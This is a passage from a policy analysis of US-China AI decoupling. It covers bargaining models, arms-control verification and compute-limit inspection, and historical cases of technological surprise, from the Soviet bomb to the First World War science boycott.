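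Whether the leader will share knowledge in return for the laggard staying out of the race depends on the gap between them. The leader will share only if the laggard might otherwise win, and the laggard will stay out only if it would probably lose. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery each round, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. Winning has a payoff of 1 per round and losing a payoff of −4. Both sides accept the bargain only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead, because the laggard prefers to race if the gap is one and the leader prefers to keep its discoveries if the gap is three or more.

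Higher stakes can make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, no deal is possible at any gap between the leader and the laggard. The laggard would now accept one however close it was, but the leader no longer fears a race enough to share its knowledge. When the stakes are high, the leader is willing to share at wider gaps, but a laggard that is close behind is harder to persuade, so a deal is possible only at intermediate gaps.

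High earnings from basic AI are the main obstacle to a bargain. If they are low, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out, sometimes without being offered anything. If they are very high, no size of gap suits both states, because a laggard far enough behind to accept the bargain is too far behind for the leader to want to share. American and Chinese companies already sell a great deal of basic AI, so their earnings could well be in the very high range. China also gets much American knowledge through papers, open models and distillation without promising anything in return, so the United States can't use that knowledge to bargain.

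Stafford and Trager count refraining from export controls as a way of sharing technology, so Washington has something to offer. Jiang Tianjiao proposed roughly this kind of trade when he suggested that the United States lift its controls if it wants cooperation, although he did not offer to give up any line of Chinese research. Chips would pass on old discoveries and also speed up new ones, so the gap might not stay constant.

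The bargain can sometimes hold even when one side can't fully observe the other. In one extension, the leader can't see whether the laggard is secretly doing research. The bargain still holds in some cases, for instance when the breakthrough is probably far off or accidents would be very harmful. In another, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, so the leader hands over one item on a fixed schedule. Stafford and Trager don't test a version that combines the two limits. They note that information can help more here than in a one-shot race, because a state can't punish a breach it can't detect.

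Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, American and Soviet negotiators had agreed to ban the spread of weapons technology. Countries without the bomb, including several that could have built one within a decade, objected that they were getting nothing in return. The superpowers then added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology, and the UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968. Of the roughly 40 countries able to build nuclear weapons, nine have done so.

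It is hard to say how much of this the bargain explains. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that American protection of allies also helped, and that Dane Swango, another scholar of the treaty, denies that the treaty was a trade at all. They also cite studies finding that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, which is a worrying precedent for sharing "basic" AI. Nuclear weapons also existed already when the treaty was signed, whereas an AI laggard would have to concede a breakthrough that nobody has made yet.

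### Why inspectors are unwelcome

Arms races are expensive, and two states could often get the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to build less, yet they rarely do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds that fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors in. But inspectors see other things too, so a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also shows how to attack the base.

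A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, and it must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring secret cheating is

[*q* + *d*(1 − *q*)]*R* ≥ *qW* − *C*.

Here *q* is the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, *d* is the chance of detecting it, and *R* is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance. *W* is what the cheater gains by succeeding, compared with being caught and punished, and *C* is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, because it is caught or because its success becomes obvious.

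Suppose that *R* is 10, *W* is 50 and *C* is 1. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success per period, *d* must be at least 33% to deter cheating. If the chance is 20%, *d* must be at least 88%. If any inspection able to detect more than 60% of cheating would also reveal enough to make an attack worthwhile, a deal is possible with the slower weapon (10%) but not with the faster one (20%). In general, a deal with inspectors is possible only if some value of *d* is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough to be safe for the inspected state.

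If spies, satellites and newspapers already provide a high enough *d*, the states can make a deal without inspectors. Decoupling lowers the *d* that each country gets from ordinary exchange, so governments will need more intrusive inspections to reach the same deal, at a time when they are probably less willing to accept them.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed to check sites that included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. At the same time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and had reportedly used inspection visits to contact plotters. American officials mostly took his resistance to inspections as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

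Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, but not armies or air forces. Britain resisted inspections because they would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles succeeded with narrower inspections. At a missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

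The documents show officials weighing this trade-off, which is good evidence that it matters, but not that it matters most. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

Their theory also implies that rivals would always reach a deal if inspections revealed nothing militarily useful. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* disagrees, arguing that both sides must be open to a deal before it makes sense to work on enforcing one. Vaynman has since argued, in a 2026 book summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that political uncertainty from changes of leadership or social unrest can open the way to arms control.

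### When the same technology serves armies and shops

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) classifies 24 weapons technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses look alike, and a closer look reveals more secrets unrelated to the deal when the technology is widely used.

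| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles from 1970: few obstacles to agreement | Warships: agreements that relied on intelligence instead of inspectors |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear fuel production: agreement with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from 1970: repeated talks, no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right corner the "dead zone". Besides modern space technology, they place cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern biotechnology there. The only agreement they found in it was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. In the anti-satellite talks, the Soviet Union wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Reagan administration concluded in a 1984 report that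 a full ban on anti-satellite weapons was unverifiable and that the inspections needed to check compliance could expose sensitive information.

They expect AI to land in the dead zone too, because military and civilian systems will probably look the same from outside and states won't want to show each other code that so many other systems will depend on. This is a forecast, since AI isn't one of the 24 technologies, and only five technologies in the dead zone support it. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, though a violation would then come to light only after the damage. A technology's position can also change. Soviet space rockets and missiles once shared launch sites, which is partly why a missile freeze failed in 1964. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and American analysts could easily tell them apart from the rockets.

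### Counting the operations in a training run

A hypothetical case shows how these conditions apply to AI. Two countries agree that nobody will use more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model without giving notice. A company declares a 90-day training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a data centre with 20,000 chips. Each chip has a theoretical maximum of 10¹⁵ operations per second and achieves 40% of that in practice, so the data centre can do about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days.

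The declared run is well under the limit, but the company could exceed it by using its spare capacity, so the inspector has to find out what the chips were doing the rest of the time. The total capacity is also uncertain. If the company's engineers secretly reach 50% utilisation instead of 40%, they gain another 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking what a developer declares and looking for what it has not declared. For this case, their scheme amounts to the following checks.

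| What the inspector must confirm | What the inspector must see | What else this could reveal | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared run happened as described | Saved copies of the model, the training data and the code | The company's most valuable secrets | Code or data designed to fool a partial check |
| The spare capacity went to other work | Records of other jobs, checked against power or network readings | Customers, research plans, military projects | Extra training within the margin of error |
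| No other large data centre took part | Chip sales, satellite images, reports from staff and spies | Sites an enemy could target | Scattered chips, or computing power rented abroad |

A company that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so thorough work on the others achieves little. For China, the weakest is probably the search for other data centres, given the Institute for Progress's estimates of rented and smuggled computing power. Even a perfect count of computing power would miss capability a company gained by distilling someone else's model.

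The inspection problem in Coe and Vaynman's model is unusually severe for AI because a spy who copies an AI model's parameters has the model, unlike a spy who steals a tank's plans and still has to build it. Repeated checks make detection more likely, though. If each weekly check independently has a 20% chance of catching an illegal training run, twelve checks have a 93% chance of catching it before it finishes.

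A limit on operations also avoids part of Vaynman and Volpe's problem, because the inspector needs to know only how large the run was, not whether the model is military or civilian. The data centre would still be full of other people's secrets, however, and the limit would apply to civilian models too. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea for the years between the wars, a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to verify but possibly too costly for the civilian economy.

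Stafford and Trager's bargain would need less precision if the company belonged to the laggard. They argue that a little cheating does little harm and might even make the laggard more willing to sign, while large-scale cheating would require hiring and purchases that are hard to hide. But the laggard couldn't learn from a count of operations whether the leader was sharing what it had promised, because a run of a given size may produce an important discovery or nothing at all.

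### Showing the inspector less

Engineers are trying to build checks for AI that, like the 1987 missile sensor, reveal the answer to one question and nothing else. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check that re-runs a small block of training inside a protected part of a computer. The computer first compares the saved model with a digital fingerprint recorded during training. It then repeats the calculation, compares the results, allowing for small numerical differences, and outputs only "pass" or "fail".

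Other designs don't require any inspection of the model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes dividing chips into small groups and limiting the connections between them, so that the groups can't exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could confirm this with cameras and visits, without seeing any code. In the invented case, the company could put its spare chips in such groups. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews a proposal to seal each AI chip in a case with a second processor that counts the chip's operations and erases its own secrets if anyone breaks in.

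Baker and colleagues believe that states could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of evidence, from features built into chips to whistleblowers and spies. Some of the technology already exists. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until much more research is done, and they think existing protected hardware can probably be hacked. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about any cheating and how loyal those people are.

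Work from 2026 mostly confirms that the technical methods are immature. *OVIG* (2026), which covers the checking of outsourced training, reports that exact replay is difficult in training systems optimised for speed. A check must therefore tolerate small differences, which may let a cheat go undetected. In principle, cryptographic proofs could show that a company followed the declared procedure without revealing the model or the data, but *OVIG* reports that they still require too much computation and are too awkward for routine large-scale training. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs. One of its examples works on decision trees, which are far simpler than the models that governments worry about.

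*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a cheaper record, a log that a developer can add to but not alter, meant to show that no undeclared training went into a model. The log covers only the model the developer hands over, so a second model trained in secret would have no log.

Rivals also have to trust the inspection equipment. A Chinese official would have little reason to believe a reading from a chip designed in America, and an American official would likewise doubt one from a chip made by Huawei. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect evidence of what a group of chips is doing without needing a processor both sides trust. It does not cover the search for undeclared chips, for which governments would still rely on export records, satellites, informants and spies.

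## Historical cases: separate programmes and unexpected advances

The formal models can't establish whether separate programmes end up surprising each other, so this section looks at historical evidence. It compares six episodes by how separate the programmes were, what the other side last estimated, when the advance came, and whether separation caused the error in that estimate.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

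The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) circulated a report giving mid-1953 as the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the agency's earlier estimates. In October 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 they doubted that one could come before 1953 but declined to name a probable date. By July 1948 they had given mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest date that was "remotely possible", in a memorandum to President Truman reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*.

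The analysts' most probable date was therefore almost four years too late, and the test came about ten months before the earliest date they had thought remotely possible. The test also ended the American monopoly on the bomb, so it met both conditions for a surprise leap.

The analysts made their estimate more definite even though they had less evidence for it, which is dangerous. The analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the American bomb project, had hoped to follow Soviet work through published papers. By March 1948, CIA field reports contained complaints that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out of the Soviet Union.

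Analysts had little information from inside the Soviet programme, so they based their forecasts on estimates of its uranium supply. Prewar geological surveys showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and the United States and Britain had taken control of the main sources elsewhere. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. A March 1948 report assumed that these controls were working and that Soviet plants were short of equipment. Steury thinks this belief probably explains why the forecast date for a Soviet bomb slipped to 1953.

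The CIA had evidence that the uranium figures were wrong. In January 1947 an informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month, when the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium a month. At that rate, the 2,200 tons of reserves the analysts credited to the Soviet Union would have lasted about three years. Instead of raising their estimate of the reserves, the analysts decided that a programme of that size was impossible and that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor.

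Soviet prospectors found very large uranium deposits in eastern Germany in 1946, according to the historian David Holloway (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *David Holloway's Interview*, 2018). By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet atomic project, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. The United States had restricted Soviet access to uranium and then forecast Soviet progress as if the restriction had worked. Anyone who predicts China's progress in AI from the number of chips Washington has allowed it to buy risks the same mistake.

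Other forecasters did better or much worse. British intelligence expected a Soviet bomb by January 1951. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, some American physicists guessed in 1946 that it would take five years. Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, told Congress that it would take twenty. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010) credits the US Air Force with getting it right. With so many guesses, at least one was likely to be close, so the Air Force's success doesn't show that nobody should have been surprised. The CIA's figure matters most because its analysts were responsible for the government's collective judgment.

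Much more information passed from the American programme to the Soviet one than the other way. Days after Hiroshima, the US government published an official account of its project, the Smyth Report, which Soviet engineers used as a general guide. Spies supplied much of the rest, about 10,000 pages of technical material, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Two of them separately passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb copied it. As late as 1950, the CIA didn't believe that the Soviets had gained anything from spying on the American project.

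Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme. Holloway's best estimate is that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, and the National Security Archive also puts the saving at a year or two. Michael Gordin doubts that espionage saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he accepts that it removed a lot of uncertainty. If Holloway is right, a Soviet bomb built without espionage would have arrived within the CIA's original range of 1950 to 1953. Espionage may therefore have made the bomb early enough to surprise the Americans, although the separation between the two programmes also hid Soviet work from them.

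The bomb was also late by the Soviets' own schedule, since Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had first promised it for 1947. Moscow did not announce the test. Burr (2019) writes that the United States found out by sampling the air over the northern Pacific, and that the CIA's director reported abnormal radioactivity to Truman on 9 September. Better detection did not lead to better forecasts. The timing of the first Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 shocked the United States again, according to the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*.

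### Sputnik and the missile gap

Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, surprised the American public in October 1957 but not the American government. The United States and the Soviet Union kept their military rocketry secret but were partly open about satellites. In 1955 each announced that it would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a programme of scientific research in nearly 70 countries, and Soviet scientists continued to discuss their plans at conferences.

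In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley use declassified files to describe what the CIA told the White House. In December 1955 the agency estimated that the Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do so that year. By July it had a report of a Soviet scientist saying that the launch would come in September or October, and Sputnik was launched on 4 October.

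Ryan and Keeley wrote for the CIA's own journal and treat the agency favourably, but they include evidence that weakens their case. According to a later review, the March estimate rested more on educated guesses than on facts. According to another, the analysts had estimated Soviet capabilities but never predicted a launch. Four days before the launch, a CIA report still gave the impression that nothing was imminent. Even so, the satellite went up in the year the analysts had named, so it wasn't a surprise leap for the government.

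Sputnik also revealed less about relative capability than the public thought. The US Army had proposed launching a satellite on a rocket it already had, about a year before the Navy's Vanguard could be ready. President Eisenhower's administration chose Vanguard because it would carry better instruments and keep the satellite project separate from military missiles. CIA officials had warned since 1954 that the first launch would bring great prestige, but Eisenhower decided that this prestige didn't justify rushing.

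American secrecy contributed a good deal to the public's surprise. James Killian, who became Eisenhower's science adviser after Sputnik, thought people were alarmed partly because they didn't know how much their own country was doing. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown Eisenhower that the Soviets weren't far ahead in long-range missiles. In November 1957 the CIA's director advised him to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower kept this ability secret. Without the photographic evidence, politicians and newspapers could assume that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead.

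The intelligence agencies soon made their own error by overestimating the Soviet missile force. In August 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 long-range missiles ready in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. In 1961, satellite photographs helped show that it had only about four, a tenth of the American number, so the "missile gap" was in America's favour. The first Soviet long-range missile was so cumbersome that Moscow built few launch sites for it and waited for better models.

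Poor information contributed to the errors of both 1949 and 1958. In the 1940s the analysts counted known uranium ore and guessed too low, while in the late 1950s they relied heavily on what Soviet factories were capable of making and guessed far too high. When information is lacking, analysts depend on whatever they can still count, which can lead them to either underestimate or overestimate a rival.

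### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encode a message, and decodes the message with a second key that they keep private.

James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed in 1970 that public-key cryptography was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, soon found a second. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the general idea and what was essentially Williamson's method. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. None of the American researchers knew of the British work, which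 GCHQ kept secret until 1997.

GCHQ could read the academic journals, but academics had almost no access to GCHQ's work. No forecast of the discovery seems to exist on either side, so nobody can test whether it was a surprise leap. GCHQ's lead of about four years changed little. The agency made little use of it, partly because the methods needed a lot of computing power for the time. The academics' version was later used to secure commerce on the internet.

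The case shows that an organisation can hide an important advance for decades. But it counts against the idea that isolated groups take different paths, because the two groups found nearly the same mathematics.

### Does secrecy cost its user more than its rival?

In *The Weapon of Openness*, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) argued that long-term secrecy weakens the country that practises it. The title comes from Niels Bohr, who called secrecy the best weapon of a dictatorship and openness the best weapon of a democracy. Kantrowitz accepted that openness helps an adversary, but argued that it helps the open society more in a long peacetime rivalry.

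Kantrowitz argues that technical progress depends on trying unexpected ideas and removing errors. An outsider with a new idea can publish it in open science, but in a secret project she has to persuade her superiors, who may have reasons to prefer the old idea. Openness matters even more for correcting what he calls "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of money, politics or prestige. Critics in open science can attack such an error in a journal, but inside a secret project the dispute becomes a political fight. Secrecy does the most damage when a project attempts a large advance, because large advances need more trial and error.

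He adds that secrecy corrupts institutions over time. Officials learn that they can use classification to hide waste or defeat a rival agency, and others copy them. This takes years, so a new organisation that recruits people from open science can keep secrets successfully for a while, as American scientists did in the Second World War. Secrecy also divides the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* makes a similar point, that citizens and most of Congress have to take the word of officials who claim inside knowledge. Eisenhower had this problem after Sputnik, when he truthfully said he was not concerned and few people believed him.

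Kantrowitz's main example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The government classified research on how an enemy might defeat the shield, so the public debate became a contest between experts who interpreted the same secrets differently. Kantrowitz bases his remedy on cryptography. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had objected to open research on codes because a handful of mathematicians might reveal to other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz replied that the NSA was in effect admitting that large secret agencies abroad would miss what a few open researchers could find. If so, the NSA might be missing things too. He proposed unclassified research on missile defence, kept separate from the classified programme, as a cheap way to find out what countermeasures an adversary might invent.

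Teller (1987), in *Secrecy in Science*, also quoted Bohr when arguing for openness, although Teller had spent much of his career on nuclear weapons and cared about security.

Critics reply that listing the costs of secrecy doesn't show that they outweigh its benefits. Kantrowitz doesn't measure how much a country or its adversary gains from the country's openness, and he admits that researchers like him are biased towards openness. Private companies routinely develop products in secret without obvious decay. The NSA and the big defence contractors have kept secrets for decades, and it isn't clear that they became steadily worse at their work. Secrecy has also had successes. Leo Szilard persuaded many physicists to withhold results on nuclear fission before the United States entered the war, which may have slowed Germany. IBM's designers knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful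 way of attacking codes, but kept quiet at the NSA's request, and academics didn't publish it until around 1990.

The GCHQ discovery, which became public eight years after Kantrowitz wrote, doesn't fully support either side. He would not have predicted that a secret agency would find the idea first, though he might have predicted that it would then do little with it. The Soviet bomb is harder for him to explain. Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his scientists which results came from spies, and many thought that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. Everyone feared punishment if the test failed. The project still succeeded four years after Stalin made it a priority. Kantrowitz could answer that it was a crisis programme and drew heavily on other people's work, but then his argument is little help in predicting what a rival can do in the first few years of secrecy.

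### Soviet computing

Soviet computing fits his argument better. Sergei Lebedev built one of the first electronic computers in continental Europe in Kyiv around 1950, largely without Western help. By the late 1960s his BESM-6 was running about a million operations per second, a respectable speed by Western standards. But Soviet industry made many incompatible machines and had too little software for them.

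At the end of the decade, the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's System/360, a family of compatible computers announced in 1964. The first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s, by which time IBM had moved on to the System/370. Soviet engineers copied that too, and were again years late.

Copying helped the Soviet Union catch up on the atomic bomb but kept it behind in computing. The copied bomb ended the American monopoly, regardless of how soon the Americans improved their own, but a computer that took seven or eight years to copy was out of date when it arrived. AI looks more like computing in this respect, because developers replace their models so often. However, distilling a model or downloading open weights takes far less time than building an IBM clone, so a copier today need not fall as far behind.

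Export controls kept many Western computers and components out of the Soviet Union, but they probably explain only part of the Soviet lag in computing. Central planning gave factories little reason to improve their products, and component quality was poor. Soviet agencies also obtained Western machines and manuals, so the isolation was far from complete.

No Soviet advance in computing caught the West unprepared. The nearest thing to an error was an overestimate by the CIA, which predicted in 1953 that the Soviet bloc would narrow its economic and technological inferiority over the next 10 to 15 years. The Los Angeles Times (1993) called this a wild miscalculation, which seems a little unfair, since the Soviet economy grew faster than the American one for much of that period. Applied to computing, the prediction was badly wrong by the 1970s, but it was too general to count as a computing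 forecast.

### China's space programme

In 2011 Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, named after Representative Frank Wolf. It bars NASA from using its funds to work bilaterally with China or Chinese companies without specific permission. Later versions let NASA go ahead if it certifies to Congress, after consulting the FBI, that the work poses no security risk.

China has since landed on the far side of the Moon (2019), put a rover on Mars (2021) and finished its own space station (2022). The amendment changed less than supporters of more cooperation often imply when they cite this record as proof that exclusion backfired. China had planned a station since 1992, and the United States had already kept China out of the International Space Station and, from 1999, treated satellites as weapons under export controls. China also had other partners, including Russia, which sold it spacecraft technology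 in the 1990s.

These advances were not a surprise, because China had published its plans. In 2010 it aimed to finish the station around 2020, so anyone who relied on the official schedule would have expected it slightly too early. A Chinese military advance did cause surprise in 2021, when China tested a hypersonic weapon that circled the globe. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, called the test close to a "Sputnik moment". NASA's scientists would probably not have learned of that programme from their Chinese colleagues even if Congress had let them work together.

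### Comparing the cases

The table's last column refers to the three ways decoupling might lead to a surprise leap: reduced visibility, a different research path, and a concealed increase in scale.

| Case | How separate? | Last estimate | What happened | Did separation cause an error? | Route supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Closed to the West, but with spies in the American project | Mid-1953; mid-1950 at the earliest | Test in August 1949 | Yes, along with too much faith in uranium figures | Reduced visibility and concealed scale |
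| Sputnik | Secret rockets, partly public satellite plans | Possible in 1957 | Launch in October 1957 | Not within the US government | None |
| Missile gap | Very limited view of Soviet missile sites | 100 Soviet missiles in 1960, perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962 | About four in 1961 | Yes, an overestimate | Reduced visibility, but without a leap |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ closed, universities open | None known | Secret discovery by 1973, open discovery by 1977 | No estimate to test | None, though it shows that an advance can stay hidden |
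| Soviet computing | Restricted trade, much copying | Only a general forecast in 1953 that the Soviet bloc would narrow the gap | A lag of several years | Unclear | None |
| China's space programme | Almost no work with NASA, but other partners | China's own plan for a station around 2020 | Station complete in 2022 | No | None |

Of the six cases, only the Soviet bomb was clearly a surprise advance. None of them supports the claim that isolation pushes a country onto a better research path. The Soviets copied the American bomb and then American computers, and GCHQ and the universities arrived at the same methods. This is weak evidence against the claim, since six cases could easily miss an uncommon outcome.

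### Why six cases can't give a rate

Suppose a government's analysts make 100 forecasts about a rival over twenty years. They get 90 right, and five of the ten they get wrong are advances that came early. Historians will write several books about those five and almost nothing about the other 95. A reader who knows only the books will think surprise is normal, though in this invented example it happens one time in twenty. People also remember Sputnik as a surprise, although it surprised newspaper readers and not the White House. Many people compared the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong model in January 2025 to Sputnik.

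Some surprise advances are missing from the historical record because they were never revealed. GCHQ could have kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret for longer than 27 years, and Western governments learned the true size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when scientists defected. Nobody knows how many other advances have stayed hidden, so the true rate of surprises could be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

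The cases also provide little evidence about complete decoupling, because hardly any of the programmes were fully cut off. Both superpowers used captured German rocket engineers, Soviet computer designers worked from IBM's machines, and the Soviet bomb project had an American blueprint. GCHQ and the universities came closest to having no exchange, but they weren't rivals.

Overestimates are probably the most under-counted of all. Analysts who miss an advance face an inquiry, as the CIA's did after 1949, while those who predict one that never comes can say that the danger has passed or that the country's response prevented it. The missile gap is famous partly because John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By the time satellite photographs disproved it, the United States was already building a much larger missile force of its own.

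## Natural experiments: what happens to science when exchange is cut

The First World War split Western science into hostile camps, and in 2018 the United States began a crackdown on research ties with China. Economists have used both breaks to estimate what scientists lose when contact with foreign colleagues ends. Their studies cover thousands of ordinary scientists, so they avoid the historians' bias towards famous surprises.

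### The First World War

Before 1914, scientists read foreign journals within weeks of publication and met often at international conferences. The war divided most of them into an Allied camp, led by Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the resulting delays using the dates that Harvard's librarians stamped on incoming journals. Before the war, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took 100. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27 during the war.

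Contact didn't resume when the war ended, because Allied scientists organised a boycott to punish scientists from the Central Powers for supporting the war. Organisers excluded Germans from every international conference in 1919, about 85% in 1920, and about half in 1924 and 1925. In 1922, scientists from neutral countries proposed readmitting scientists from the Central Powers, but the Allied majority refused, and the boycott lasted until June 1926. Germany had no delegates at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1920 or 1924, but sent the second-largest delegation in 1928. Albert Einstein was the only German invited to the Solvay Conferences in physics in 1921 and 1924, and he declined the second invitation because none of his German colleagues had been invited.

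Citations indicate how much less knowledge passed between the enemy camps after 1914. The share of a paper's references that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by 22 percentage points relative to the share that went to research from home. Iaria and colleagues describe this as a decline of about 85%. That figure somewhat overstates how much less scientists cited enemy research, because the measure also falls when they cite more work from home.

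Scientists probably cited less recent enemy research because they hadn't seen it. If they had known about it and refused to cite it, they should also have stopped citing enemy papers from before the war, which were already in their libraries, but citations to those papers didn't dip. Papers from neutral countries showed no comparable drop in foreign citations.

To find out whether this ignorance mattered, Iaria and colleagues measured how much scientists had depended on the enemy's best work. They defined frontier research as papers that ended up among the most-cited 1% in their field, counting citations up to the present. For each field in each country, they calculated what share of the frontier research scientists cited before the war came from home, from allies and from the enemy camp. American biochemists took 32% of theirs from the enemy camp, mainly Germany, which led the world in biochemistry.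 American biologists took only 6%. The war therefore cut American biochemists off from much more of the research they used than it did biologists in the same country.

The comparison subtracts one group's change from the other's. Suppose biologists went from 0.50 papers a year each to 0.40, and biochemists from 0.45 to 0.20. The biologists' fall of 0.10 represents the general disruption of the war. The biochemists fell by 0.25, so the extra 0.15 is the estimated effect of losing German research. The figures for each group are invented, but 0.15 papers a year is the actual estimate, a reduction of 33%. For physicists in Italy, one of the groups that had relied most on research from the enemy camp, the estimated loss was 55% compared with scientists who had cited frontier research only from home.

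The quality of the work fell too. Before the war, a scientist in a field that depended on foreign frontier research had about a one in a thousand chance each year of publishing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination. The break is estimated to have eliminated that chance, though this estimate is rougher because the data included only 234 nominees. Scientists who had relied on the enemy's frontier research also introduced fewer new scientific terms, such as "magnetron", and fewer terms that later appeared in American patents. The more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the less productive half. A few excellent scientists seem to have depended heavily on a small amount of excellent foreign work.

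The war could have harmed these fields in other ways, for instance because graduate students were drafted or professors moved into weapons research. Iaria and colleagues found much the same result when they left out chemists, who did most of the weapons work, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They also found a sharp drop among scientists within the United States, where no battles took place. Their weakest result is the comparison between fields that relied on frontier research from allied countries and fields that relied on the enemy's. The first group seemed to lose about half as much, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure the losses differed. Part of the effect may therefore come from something that hurt every field that depended on foreign research.

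The scientists who had relied on enemy research had still not caught up by 1930, when the data end, even though the boycott had been lifted four years earlier.

The study also provides the best evidence so far on whether separated scientists take different research paths. Iaria and colleagues compared the titles of papers using a statistical method that recognises related words, such as "manifold" and "topology". After 1914, papers from the two camps became less alike by about half a standard deviation, relative to papers from the same country. The similarity didn't return to its prewar level until 1930. None of the six historical cases had shown such a divergence. But the titles show only the papers' topics, so they can't be used to judge the methods. During the same years, the scientists who had lost the most contact produced fewer papers and fewer breakthroughs, so taking different paths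 did not lead them to better research.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Department of Justice launched the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute Chinese economic espionage. Few of the cases included that charge, and many concerned scientists who hadn't disclosed Chinese affiliations or income while receiving American grants. The National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research, had begun their own investigations three months earlier. The department ended the programme in early 2022.

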